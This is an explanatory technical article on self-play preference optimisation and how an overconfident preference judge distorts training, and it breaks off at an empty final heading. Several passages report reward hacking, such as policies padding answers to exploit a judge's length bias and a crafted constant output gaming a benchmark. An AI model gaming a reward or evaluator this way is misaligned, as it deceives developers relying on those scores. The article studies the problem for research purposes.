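# Reward hacking and policy degeneration in self-play preference optimisation with an overconfident preference judge

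## What is self-play preference optimisation, and what does it assume about its judge?

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt. A second, usually much smaller model estimates how often each answer would beat the others, and training makes the winners more probable and the losers less so. The procedure repeats with new prompts and the updated model. Wu, Sun and colleagues introduced SPPO in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) as a way to bring chat models closer to human preferences without new human labels or a stronger model to imitate.

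The policy is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The judge, also called the preference judge or preference oracle, is the model that compares answers.

The policy learns nearly everything in this loop from the judge, so the judge's mistakes matter. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *S-SPPO* that the commonly used judge often gives a near-certain win to one of two answers that mean the same thing. They argued that SPPO then trains the policy on differences that do not exist, which makes the policy worse. To assess that argument, we need to know how SPPO uses the judge's numbers.

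### Learning from comparisons

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to put an absolute score on one, so most alignment methods start from comparisons. The classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns the comparisons into scores. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt has a hidden reward r(y), and that the chance of y beating another answer y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

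P(y ≻ y′) = exp r(y) / (exp r(y) + exp r(y′)) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

The sign ≻ means "beats", and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This formula is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit a reward model to human comparisons, then train the policy to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference policy π₀, usually the model they started with.

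Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. The penalised problem has an exact solution, in which an answer's reward equals, up to a constant, a multiple of its log-ratio: the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Putting that into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for a winning answer y⁺ and a losing answer y⁻:

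DPO loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can shrink while both answers become less probable, as long as the losing answer's probability falls faster.

A reward function scores all answers on one scale, but human preferences may not fit on a single scale. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, and three equally large groups of people. The first group always prefers B to A, the second always prefers A to C, and the third always prefers C to B. On every other pair, each group is indifferent and tosses a coin. Overall, B beats A two times in three, A beats C two times in three, and C beats B two times in three. To match these preferences, a reward function would need r(B)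 > r(A) > r(C) > r(B), which is impossible. The cycle appears when the groups are combined, even though nobody in the example has circular preferences.

This causes a practical problem even when the data only come close to a cycle. If the first group is slightly smaller than the other two, a Bradley-Terry model gives A a slightly higher reward, and a policy that maximises reward will always answer A. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that noise in the training data often decides such near-ties, so the winner is arbitrary and the other options vanish from the policy's output.

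### The preference game

The alternative is to work with the pairwise probabilities directly. Munos and colleagues interpret P(y ≻ y′) as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The only structural requirement is that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1.

Now let two players each choose a policy. Each policy produces an answer, and each player's payoff is the probability that its own answer wins. The payoffs always sum to 1, which makes this a two-player constant-sum game. Its solution is the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

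π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

This policy is the von Neumann winner and also the Nash equilibrium of the game. No other policy beats it more than half the time. The minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, provided policies may randomise. In the example above, the von Neumann winner gives A, B and C a third of the time each. If the first group's share drops to 1/3 − ε, the equilibrium gives C with probability 1/3 − ε and the other two with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each, so a small change in the population changes the policy only slightly. If preferences do follow a single reward, the von Neumann winner is the policy that maximises it.

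Solving a two-player game would normally mean training two models against each other, which is expensive and often unstable. Swamy and colleagues proved that one is enough. Start both players from the same policy. Because the two win probabilities sum to 1, both players face the same loss, make the same update and remain copies of each other in every later round. A single model playing against its current self therefore follows the same path, and this is the "self-play" in the name. (Their own algorithm, SPO, has the same full name as SPPO, but they developed it separately and tested it on continuous control tasks.)

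### From the game to a loss function

To solve the game, Wu and colleagues use multiplicative weights, an algorithm that Freund and Schapire applied to repeated games in the 1990s. In round t, every answer's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its win rate:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ)) / Z

The win rate P(y ≻ πₜ) is the average probability that y beats an answer sampled from the current policy. The step size η controls how fast the policy moves, and Z normalises the new probabilities so that they add up to 1. With η = 1, two answers that each have probability 0.5 and have win rates of 0.6 and 0.4 would move to about 0.55 and 0.45.

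Nobody can carry out this update directly, because a language model has far too many possible answers. Taking logarithms turns it into a separate equation for each answer:

log( πₜ₊₁(y) / πₜ(y) ) = η · P(y ≻ πₜ) − log Z

The left side is the log-ratio, which is easy to compute for any answer one has in hand. So one can sample answers from πₜ and train the network to make the two sides agree, by minimising the squared difference between them:

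( log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − [ η · P(y ≻ πₜ) − log Z ] )²

Two terms are still unknown. For the win rate, Wu and colleagues sample K answers to the prompt and average the judge's probabilities over them. The term log Z is more awkward, since estimating it takes further samples and many more calls to the judge. Sibling methods such as Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) avoid the problem by subtracting one answer's equation from another's, which cancels log Z. Wu and colleagues keep the equations separate and replace log Z with the constant η/2. They derive that value for the case where every verdict is a coin flip between 0 and 1 and K grows without limit, so it is an approximation with a condition attached. The loss becomes

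( log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η · (P̂(y) − ½) )²

where P̂(y) is the estimated win rate. An answer that ties with the rest has a target of zero, and its probability should stay where it is. A win rate above one half gives a positive target and one below gives a negative target. The distance from one half, the preference margin, sets the size of the target. Unlike DPO, which fixes only the gap between winner and loser, SPPO gives each answer a target of its own.

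### The convergence theorem and the practice

Wu and colleagues prove that this scheme approaches the von Neumann winner, under three conditions:

- The problem is realisable, meaning that the network can represent the exact update and training finds it.
- The step size η is of order 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.
- The final product is the average of all T policies, which amounts to picking one of them at random for each prompt.

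The margin by which the best possible opponent beats the averaged policy then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The theorem holds for any judge because it concerns only the equilibrium of the game that the judge's probabilities define. If those probabilities are wrong, the policy converges to the solution of a game that doesn't reflect the true preferences.

In their experiments, Wu and colleagues set η to 1000, run three rounds and evaluate each round's policy separately, treating the last as the end product. The theorem instead concerns the averaged policy. It fixes η only up to a constant, so the value 1000 does not directly contradict it. But the inequality behind the proof holds for any η, and at 1000 it gives no meaningful guarantee. It ensures only that the averaged policy wins at least 0.05% of comparisons against its strongest opponent, minus a term that depends on how far that opponent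 is from the starting model. At equilibrium the figure would be 50%.

Using the last policy instead of the average is a separate departure from the theory. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) explains that in algorithms of this family only the average converges, while the individual policies can keep circling the equilibrium. Practitioners rarely deploy the average because they would have to store and run every past model. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that DNO's guarantees rest on conditions that a neural network need not meet, and that the practical version does not inherit those guarantees. SPPO's loss is derived from theory, but whether three rounds of training with it improve a model has to be tested by experiment.

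### The standard pipeline

Most of the evidence on SPPO comes from one set-up, which Wu and colleagues took from an earlier project by the company Snorkel and Chen and colleagues later copied closely. The set-up starts from either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 or Llama-3-8B-Instruct, open chat models that are small and old by 2026 standards.

The prompts come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 questions and instructions drawn from several older collections. UltraFeedback also contains answers and ratings, but SPPO discards them. SPPO splits the prompts into three portions, one for each round, so that the policy never trains on the same prompt in more than one round. For each prompt, the current policy samples five answers.

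The judge is PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters trained on human preference data. It takes a prompt and two answers, y and y′, and returns a relative score s(y, y′), which is positive if it favours y. The logistic function turns the score into a probability, P(y ≻ y′) = σ(s(y, y′)). Because PairRM scores pairs rather than single answers, its preferences can form cycles, which suits a method built for general preferences.

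Each answer's average score against the five samples determines its rank, and only the highest- and lowest-ranked answers go into training. An answer's win rate, which sets its target, is its average probability of beating the same five samples, counting a comparison with itself as one half. PairRM's win rates on held-out prompts also determine which hyperparameters to use. Chen and colleagues report that the whole round takes about 66 minutes on eight H100 GPUs for the Llama model, most of it spent generating and judging the answers.

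To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a prompt asks why ice floats. Answer A is correct and clear, B is correct but terse, C is correct but muddled, D contains an error and E is off topic. Suppose the judge's score for each pair is how many places apart the two answers are in this order. Each entry below is the probability that the answer on the left beats the one at the top.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Win rate | Target at η = 1000 |
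|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 | +309 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.67 | +167 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.33 | −167 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.19 | −309 |

Training uses answers A and E, with log-ratio targets of +309 and −309 respectively. B, C and D affect the result only through the averages.

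The target for A is impossible to reach, because it would multiply the answer's probability by about 10¹³⁴ and no probability can exceed 1. If A is 200 tokens long and the policy gives each token a probability of one half, its log-ratio can never rise above 139. In practice, the target therefore acts as a push on the log-ratio. Every log-ratio is zero at the start of a round, so an answer with twice the margin gets twice the push. That is desirable in this example because A really is much better than E.

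### What the judge has to get right

To work as intended, the method needs a judge that picks the right winner and also estimates the probability of that win correctly. Suppose people would prefer one answer to another 55% of the time, but the judge gives 95%. The judge has picked the right winner, but the comparison adds 0.45 to the sum that determines the margin instead of 0.05, which is nine times the correct amount.

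A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people prefer the first answer. For example, across all the comparisons where it gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer that answer 70% of the time. A judge is overconfident if its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the true frequencies are. Chen and colleagues point out that SPPO implicitly assumes a calibrated judge, because it treats estimated win rates as precise regression targets.

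SPPO can express a near-tie, which DPO with plain win-or-lose labels cannot. This is an advantage if the judge reports near-ties as such. Exact copies are tied by definition, but if one word differs, the probability comes from the judge. If the judge wrongly reports a clear preference, nothing else in the pipeline would catch the error. When all five answers have the same meaning and quality and differ only in wording or trivial detail, the procedure still selects the highest- and lowest-ranked and trains on them.

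Random noise in the estimates seems to matter less. When Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from two answers, the final length-controlled win rate on their main benchmark was 28.3%, compared with 28.5% when they used five. This is somewhat reassuring about sampling error, but sampling more answers doesn't correct a judge that is consistently overconfident about a certain kind of pair.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, raise a related worry about game-based methods in general. Because these methods treat estimated preferences as fixed truth, a policy may concentrate on answers whose lead is too small to distinguish from noise, and a small change in the estimates could reverse the order. They call this "fragile consensus". They are concerned with margins that are small in the estimates themselves, whereas Chen and colleagues describe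 an arguably worse problem for SPPO, a judge whose estimated margin is wide when the true one is close to zero.

### Benchmarks, reward hacking and degeneration

Three benchmarks supply most of the measurements in this literature. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model chooses between a model's answers to 805 instructions and those of GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark reports a win rate, usually alongside a length-controlled one that corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions on topics such as writing, coding and mathematics, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard uses pairwise judging like AlpacaEval's on 500 difficult user queries chosen to separate models clearly.

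All three use a language model as the evaluator, so they have biases of their own. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration by Zheng and colleagues in which a "model" that returned the same specially crafted text to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

Reward hacking means raising the judge's score without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure. A policy can exploit a learned preference judge in the same way as a reward model, because both are proxies for human preference, although Munos and colleagues suggested that learning from preferences directly, without a reward model, might avoid the problem. Wu and colleagues saw a probable case in their experiments with IPO, a relative of DPO. With PairRM as the judge, each round of IPO beat the one before, and the third beat SPPO's third. Meanwhile, IPO's length-controlled win rate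 on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 23.8% to 20.1%, and its answers grew from about 1,700 to 2,800 characters. Wu and colleagues believe IPO was exploiting PairRM's preference for longer answers.

Policy degeneration is a loss of quality, diversity or fluency in the policy's output during training. It can accompany reward hacking, but either can occur alone. A policy that learns to pad its answers may score higher while remaining as fluent and accurate as before, which is hacking without degeneration. Degeneration without hacking can occur when the policy is trained on arbitrary verdicts between near-identical answers. It may then lose quality without raising the judge's score, because there was no consistent preference to exploit. A falling benchmark score could reflect either problem, and telling them apart requires at least the training judge's score and an independent measure from the same rounds.

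## Do real judges give confident verdicts on near-identical answers?

Chen and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that judges declare clear winners between answers that people would consider equal. Some judges do this with some kinds of answer, but others call a tie nearly every time, at least when the prompt allows one. The direct evidence about PairRM, the judge in the SPPO experiments, is a few plots that are suggestive but hard to interpret.

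### When is one half the right answer?

Written as a formula, calibration means that for every probability p,

Pr( people prefer y to y′, given that the judge says P(y ≻ y′) = p ) = p

To check this, researchers collect comparisons that people have also voted on and group them by the probability the judge gave its preferred answer. For each group, they measure the gap between that probability and how often people agreed with the judge. If the judge gives about 90% and people agree 70% of the time, the gap is 20 points. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

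Because this is an average, it can hide errors on a particular kind of pair. Suppose a judge always gives its favourite answer a 90% chance of being the one people prefer. In one comparison out of nine, the answers are near-identical and people agree with the judge 50% of the time. In the other eight, they agree 95% of the time. Overall agreement is then 90%, so the judge is perfectly calibrated on average but badly overconfident on the near-identical pairs. A useful test has to look at those pairs separately.

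One half is the right probability when people have no reason to choose, and also when they do have preferences but split evenly, as they might between a formal and a casual reply. Ties can therefore occur between very different answers. Conversely, answers that look alike don't always tie:

- "Leave early, because the road is icy" and "The road is icy, so leave early" have the same meaning and quality. One half is right.
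- "17 × 24 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 418" differ by one digit, but only the first is correct. A probability close to 1 is right.
- Two letters are identical except that one contains a misspelt word. The difference is trivial, but if nine readers in ten notice it and prefer the clean version, the calibrated probability is 90%.

The misspelt letter is a problem for SPPO that better calibration wouldn't fix. A preference probability measures how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would favour the clean letter by a wide margin, and SPPO would push the policy towards it as hard as towards a large improvement in quality that 90% of people prefer.

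### PairRM's margins on similar answers

Chen and colleagues took the pairs of winning and losing answers that SPPO trains on and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then plotted each pair's cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, against its preference margin. Large margins persist above a similarity of 0.9, whereas they would shrink towards zero as the similarity approached 1 if PairRM treated similar answers as near-ties.

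The main plot uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an encoder with 22.7 million parameters. Two larger encoders, nomic-embed-text-v1.5 and jina-embeddings-v3, produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues do not report how many pairs lie above 0.9 or their average margin, so the plots show that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

The main weakness of this measurement is that similar embeddings do not imply equal quality. Encoders mostly capture what a text is about, and five answers from one model to one prompt will usually be about the same thing. A general-purpose encoder would probably give the two multiplication answers above almost identical embeddings. Chen and colleagues note that a single negation sign can change the meaning of an answer, and that most off-the-shelf encoders are not sensitive enough to such changes. They report no human ratings of the pairs with similarity above 0.9,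 so some of PairRM's confident verdicts may have been correct.

Switching encoders doesn't solve this, since all three probably share the weakness, but it does help check whether truncation explains the result. According to its documentation, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 reads only the first 256 word pieces of a text by default, or roughly 200 English words. The Llama models in these experiments write about 2,000 characters per answer on AlpacaEval 2.0, or roughly 350 words. Chen and colleagues don't mention changing the default. If they kept it, the main plot may compare little more than the first half of many answers. The other two encoders accept much longer texts and show the same pattern, so truncation is unlikely to be the main explanation.

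Selection also makes wide margins more likely, because the winner and loser are the answers that PairRM ranked highest and lowest out of five. If the five answers were equally good and their scores were pure noise, drawn from a standard normal distribution, two picked at random would differ by 1.13 on average, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 76%. The highest and lowest would differ by 2.33 on average, which gives 91%. The plots therefore probably exaggerate PairRM's confidence about a typical pair of similar answers. They still describe the pairs that SPPO learns from, because SPPO makes the same selection.

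Finally, the plotted margin comes from an answer's win rate against all five samples, including itself, rather than from the judge's verdict on the two answers alone. It therefore cannot exceed 0.4, and a certain win over the loser, with ties against everything else, would produce a margin of only 0.1. A winner with a wide margin must also have beaten other samples, which may have been quite different from it.

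PairRM may still be partly at fault, though. If it treated the winner and loser as interchangeable, their average scores would be about equal. Because these are the top and bottom of the ranking, all five answers would be roughly tied and the margins would be small. They aren't, so PairRM must be separating the two answers, but the plots can't show whether it is wrong to do so.

### Tests on copies, rewrites and equally valid answers

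A better test controls the content of the answers, most simply by giving the judge two exact copies. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, using 102 answers from a public benchmark and allowing ties. Two Qwen models, each tested with a neutral and a strict prompt, never picked a winner. When Usami and colleagues repeated the test with two newer models, the only false preferences came from gpt-oss-120b with the neutral prompt, on 2 of the 102 pairs.

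Reworded answers are much harder to judge. In a smaller experiment with ten synthetic tasks, Usami and colleagues tested judges on 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same checklist of requirements. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Verdicts that named a winner | Pairs where the same answer won twice | Pairs where the same position won twice | Pairs with one winner and one tie |
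|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 2 | 58 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 27 | 32 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26% | 0 | 5 | 21 |

All three judges had called a tie on all 40 ordinary exact copies, so passing that test does not guarantee that a judge will behave well on rewordings.

The table also shows two kinds of error. Llama-3.1-8B almost always chose by position, so averaging its verdicts over both orders would turn nearly all of them into ties. Qwen2.5-14B preferred the same wording in both orders in 27 pairs, and averaging would not remove those preferences. Some of them may be legitimate, because two answers can meet the same checklist while one is better written. Usami and colleagues treat the experiment as exploratory and leave such natural-language pairs out of their main benchmark results, because nobody had independently confirmed that the answers were equivalent.

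In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and altered the texts in 28 ways that should not affect the ranking. They tested ten of the judges that scored highest on the original benchmark: seven reward models that score each answer separately and three language models that compare the two answers.

When Llama-3-70B paraphrased the prompt and both answers, the judges' accuracy fell by about 8 to 16 points, in one case from 91% to 75%. Replacing letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets, a change readers cannot see, reduced another judge's accuracy from 90% to 51%, about the same as guessing.

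This evidence about near-identical answers is indirect, because both answers in a pair change at once, the paraphrases may not be perfect, and the main measure is whether the better answer still wins. But Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found that the scores often changed a lot, even for some changes that barely affected accuracy. For a reward model that scores answers separately, different scores for an answer and its paraphrase amount to a preference between the two.

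*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also tests judges on questions with many equally good answers, using a subset of 102 prompts called Ties. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow and has seven correct answers. A judge does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones.

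The benchmark's top 21 models score between 67 and 91 out of 100 on this subset. Malik and colleagues also trained reward models, and the best one for each combination of base model and training data scores between 49 and 88. So arbitrary preferences among correct answers are common enough to lower the scores of good judges.

However, the test can miss the error that matters to SPPO, because it compares the gaps between scores with each other and not with zero. A reward model could score "red" 3 points above "green", which corresponds to a 95% chance of winning, and still pass if the wrong answers were further behind. "Red" and "green" are also different answers, not two wordings of the same answer.

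None of these test results are for PairRM. They make Chen and colleagues' reading of the plots more plausible, since much larger judges react strongly to changes that shouldn't matter, but we can't infer from them how often PairRM does so.

### Why judges become overconfident

Reward models usually learn from pairs in which one answer is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", with no label for a tie, although some developers do include one. Some prompts for language-model judges also rule out ties. For example, a template in *CARE* (2026) requires the judge to pick a side even when the responses are very close.

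The pairwise format also encourages judges to pick a winner. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines 3,662 pairs of answers that a judge had scored equally when rating them one at a time, although the reference standard preferred one of them. When the judge compared the two answers directly, it named a winner in 97.9% of cases and was right 78.5% of the time. Choosing was useful here because every pair contained a real difference, but the same habit would do harm on pairs without one.

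Forced choices do not produce overconfidence by themselves. If many people label the same tied pair and split evenly, the training loss is lowest when the model gives 50%. The difficulty comes when a pair appears with a single label, because the model can then fit that label as if it were certain. For a score gap Δ between the chosen and the rejected answer, the standard loss is

loss = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

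The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.002 at a gap of 6. It keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum. If the training data are separable, meaning that the model can rank every pair as labelled, then multiplying all its scores by ten lowers the loss further without changing any ranking.

The same multiplication inflates differences that should be negligible. If the scores of two near-identical answers differ by 0.2, the preferred one has a 55% chance of winning. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the gap to 2 and the chance to 88%.

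In practice the gaps stay finite, because real labels contradict one another and training stops after a few passes over the data. But developers have little reason to stop early to improve calibration. Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes improves reward models. Outside the Ties subset, their benchmark checks only whether the correct answer ranks first, so it doesn't penalise overconfidence.

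Surface cues help determine which answer gets the inflated win. If longer answers tend to win in the training data, the judge can learn to reward length, and length may then decide between two answers that are otherwise equal. In Wu and colleagues' IPO experiment, answers became much longer as PairRM rated them more highly, which suggests that PairRM has learned this cue.

*reWordBench* contains more extreme cases. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, the correct answers always used one layout and the wrong answers another. Swapping the layouts reduced one judge's accuracy from 95% to 73%. On Python questions, adding the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the wrong one reduced a judge's accuracy from 96% to 10%.

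Exact ties are also rare for a minor technical reason. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that judges with nearly continuous scores almost never give two answers the same value, so a tie has to be defined as a difference below some chosen tolerance. This matters little for SPPO, because a probability of 51% would barely affect its updates.

### Do stronger judges do better?

In some tests they do, by a wide margin. The clearest evidence comes from code, where Usami and colleagues could prove that two answers were equivalent. They built 96 small programming tasks, each with a reference program, an equivalent program written differently, and a faulty one. A computer checked the programs on every permitted input. But three newer judges (qwen3.8-flash-next, gpt-oss-120b and nemotron-3-super) called a tie on all 96 equivalent pairs, in both orders and with both prompts.

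When one program was faulty, qwen3.8-flash-next chose the correct one at least 95% of the time and gpt-oss-120b always did, so neither model was simply calling everything a tie. Both recognised equivalent programs despite different wording, and mostly caught small changes that broke a program. However, the test was fairly easy, because the programs came from eight simple templates and the prompt told the judges to ignore style, length and efficiency.

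Size also seems to help. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same combined data, the Ties score rose from 76 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 88 with a 70-billion-parameter one. With Tulu models, which other developers fine-tuned from the same Llama base models, the score rose from 61 to 83.

Strong models can still fail badly when an answer has a conspicuous surface cue. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source titles, citation markers or similar decoration, but no relevant facts, to 200 answers to factual questions. Although the judges could call a tie, with an ordinary prompt GPT-5.5 chose the decorated version 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. The added length did not account for the effect, and the judges often explained their choice by calling the decorated answer better supported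 or easier to verify.

Zhao and colleagues accept that citations benefit readers in tasks where traceability matters. They also collected 1,000 pairs with naturally occurring differences of this kind. Two human annotators checked 200 of these pairs, and both rated 183 equivalent. But the three percentages above come from the artificially decorated pairs, so they measure how sensitive the judges are to this cue, not how often the judges make the error in ordinary use.

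A stricter prompt removes the false preferences but also makes judges miss real differences. Zhao and colleagues tested prompts that increasingly discouraged judges from rewarding citations. The strictest required a tie unless the answers clearly differed in substance. They then used 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion but the decorated one omitted or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the complete answer only 2% of the time, and the other two judges did so 11% to 15%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

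The judges could still recognise plainly wrong answers, with at least 93% accuracy in the reported tests. They had lost the ability to detect real but moderate differences. Zhao and colleagues largely restored it by having the judge first rewrite both answers in a common format without the citations and then compare them. With this method, the three commercial judges chose the more complete answer 97% to 100% of the time.

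Judges can also call ties too often without a strict prompt. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) covers a different task, deciding which of two passages is more relevant to a search query. The judges called ties in roughly 24% to 45% of comparisons between passages with different relevance grades, and more often when the grades were close. When they did choose, they were almost equally confident whether right or wrong.

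*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-0528 usually give confidence levels of 90% to 100%, while their accuracy is well below that. GPT-4o's expected calibration error was between 39 and 47 points, depending on how the researchers obtained its confidence. These figures do not isolate near-identical answers, but they suggest that a more capable judge may pick the right winner more often and still not provide the accurate probabilities that SPPO needs.

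Chen and colleagues expect better reward models to reduce the problem only partly, though they give no measurements for such models. They also argue that large judges are too expensive for self-play, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. With five samples per prompt, a round of about 20,000 prompts needs 200,000 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues give a price of roughly $20 per thousand comparisons with GPT-5.5, or about $4,000 a round. That is far more than PairRM costs to run, but it seems well within a commercial developer's budget.

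## How does a confident verdict on near-identical answers change the policy?

When the judge gives a confident verdict on two near-identical answers, SPPO pushes them apart as hard as it would a good answer and a bad one. If the two targets are opposite, the update mostly affects the words that differ, so the policy becomes more likely to use one wording than the other. Chen and colleagues also argue that such verdicts make training unstable, but this is less certain because common optimisers remove much of the effect of larger gradients.

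### A single update

Write m(y) for an answer's signed margin, P̂(y) − ½, which is positive for winners and negative for losers. Differentiating the SPPO loss with respect to the network's parameters gives

gradient = 2 · ( log-ratio − η · m(y) ) · ∇log π(y)

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. At the start of a round the log-ratio is zero, so the step is proportional to η · m(y) · ∇log π(y), where ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that raises the answer's log-probability fastest.

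Chen and colleagues give the same gradient but define the margin as an absolute distance from one half. Taken literally, their formula would give a losing response with a win rate of 0.1 a target of +400, and training would make that response more probable. Their loss and algorithm both use the signed value, so this is probably an error in the write-up that did not affect the experiments.

At η = 1000, the approximation for the start of a round holds for much longer than that, because the push on a winner weakens only as its log-ratio approaches the target. In the earlier 200-token example, the log-ratio could reach at most 139, so with a target of 400 the push would never drop below 65% of its initial strength. A loser can reach its target, since its log-probability has no lower limit.

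Training also stops early. Wu and colleagues keep the model from the first pass over about 20,000 prompts, or roughly 310 updates in batches of 64. Their learning-rate schedule covers 18 passes and warms up over the first tenth, so the learning rate has reached only a little over half its peak by then. These few, small updates probably do more than the loss to keep the policy close to its starting point.

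### Five paraphrases

Suppose the prompt again asks why ice floats, but this time all five samples are paraphrases of the same correct answer. An overconfident judge ranks them strictly and gives the higher-ranked one a 100% chance of winning every comparison. With each answer's comparison with itself counted as one half, the win rates and targets are:

| Judge's ranking | Win rate | SPPO target at η = 1000 | Target with the exact log Z | SPPO target with a calibrated judge |
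|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.9 | +400 | +1.6 | 0 |
| 2nd | 0.7 | +200 | −198.4 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 0 | −398.4 | 0 |
| 4th | 0.3 | −200 | −598.4 | 0 |
| 5th | 0.1 | −400 | −798.4 | 0 |

SPPO trains on the first and last paraphrases, with targets of +400 and −400. Five answers ranging from excellent to useless would get the same targets from this judge, because the targets depend only on the win rates. In the earlier example, where the answers differed in quality and the judge was less extreme, the best and worst got +309 and −309. SPPO therefore pushes the policy harder on the paraphrases than on the answers that differed in quality.

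A smaller error by the judge shifts the targets proportionally less. If the judge gave the higher-ranked paraphrase a 75% chance in every comparison, the two targets would be +200 and −200.

With a calibrated judge, the pair would still go into training, but at first it would not change the policy. If training on other prompts then changed the probability of either paraphrase, the squared-error loss would push that probability back towards its old value.

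### The error in log Z

Overconfidence also breaks SPPO's approximation of log Z by η/2, which is 500 here. With a calibrated judge and five tied paraphrases, that value is exactly right. With the strict ranking, an estimate from the same five answers gives

log Z = log[ (e⁹⁰⁰ + e⁷⁰⁰ + e⁵⁰⁰ + e³⁰⁰ + e¹⁰⁰) / 5 ] ≈ 900 − log 5 ≈ 898.4

The winner's exact target is therefore 900 − 898.4 = 1.6, which is log 5. The exact update would multiply the winner's probability by five and reduce the probabilities of the other four to nearly zero. If the five paraphrases were equally likely and the only possible answers, the policy would then produce one wording instead of five, and its answers would be no better.

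Wu and colleagues derive the value η/2 for log Z from coin-flip verdicts, but their appendix also covers a judge that ranks answers strictly. With that judge, log Z approaches log((e^η − 1)/η) as the number of answers grows without limit. This is about 0.54η when η is 1, but about 993 when η is 1000, so at the larger setting only answers that beat more than 99.3% of the others should gain any probability. Wu and colleagues chose η/2 partly because human preferences can be inconsistent, and they suggest that developers could tune the constant.

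With only five answers, log Z rarely equals η/2, even if the judge decides each comparison by a coin flip. Only 24 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes of the ten comparisons give every answer exactly two wins. In all the others, some answer wins at least three of its four comparisons, so its win rate is at least 0.7 and log Z is at least 698.

Real differences in quality also make the approximation inaccurate. In the earlier example with five answers of different quality, log Z is about 808. Overconfidence extends the error to prompts where the approximation would otherwise have been accurate.

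The error may not do much harm. Using 500 instead of 898.4 raises the winner's and loser's targets by the same amount, so the gap between them is 800 either way. Wu and colleagues compare the constant to a baseline in policy-gradient methods, which are reinforcement-learning algorithms that raise the probability of highly rewarded outputs. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged if the outputs are random samples from the current policy. SPPO meets that condition only loosely, because it trains on the best and worst of five outputs and doesn't draw new samples as the policy changes within a round.

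*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) derives SPPO's loss without log Z. It starts from a different objective, which penalises the average squared size of a reward proportional to the log-ratio, and arrives at the same target, η times the signed margin. The +400 target is exact for this objective. But SPPO's convergence theorem assumes the original multiplicative-weights update, so this derivation does not restore the convergence guarantee.

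### Where the push lands

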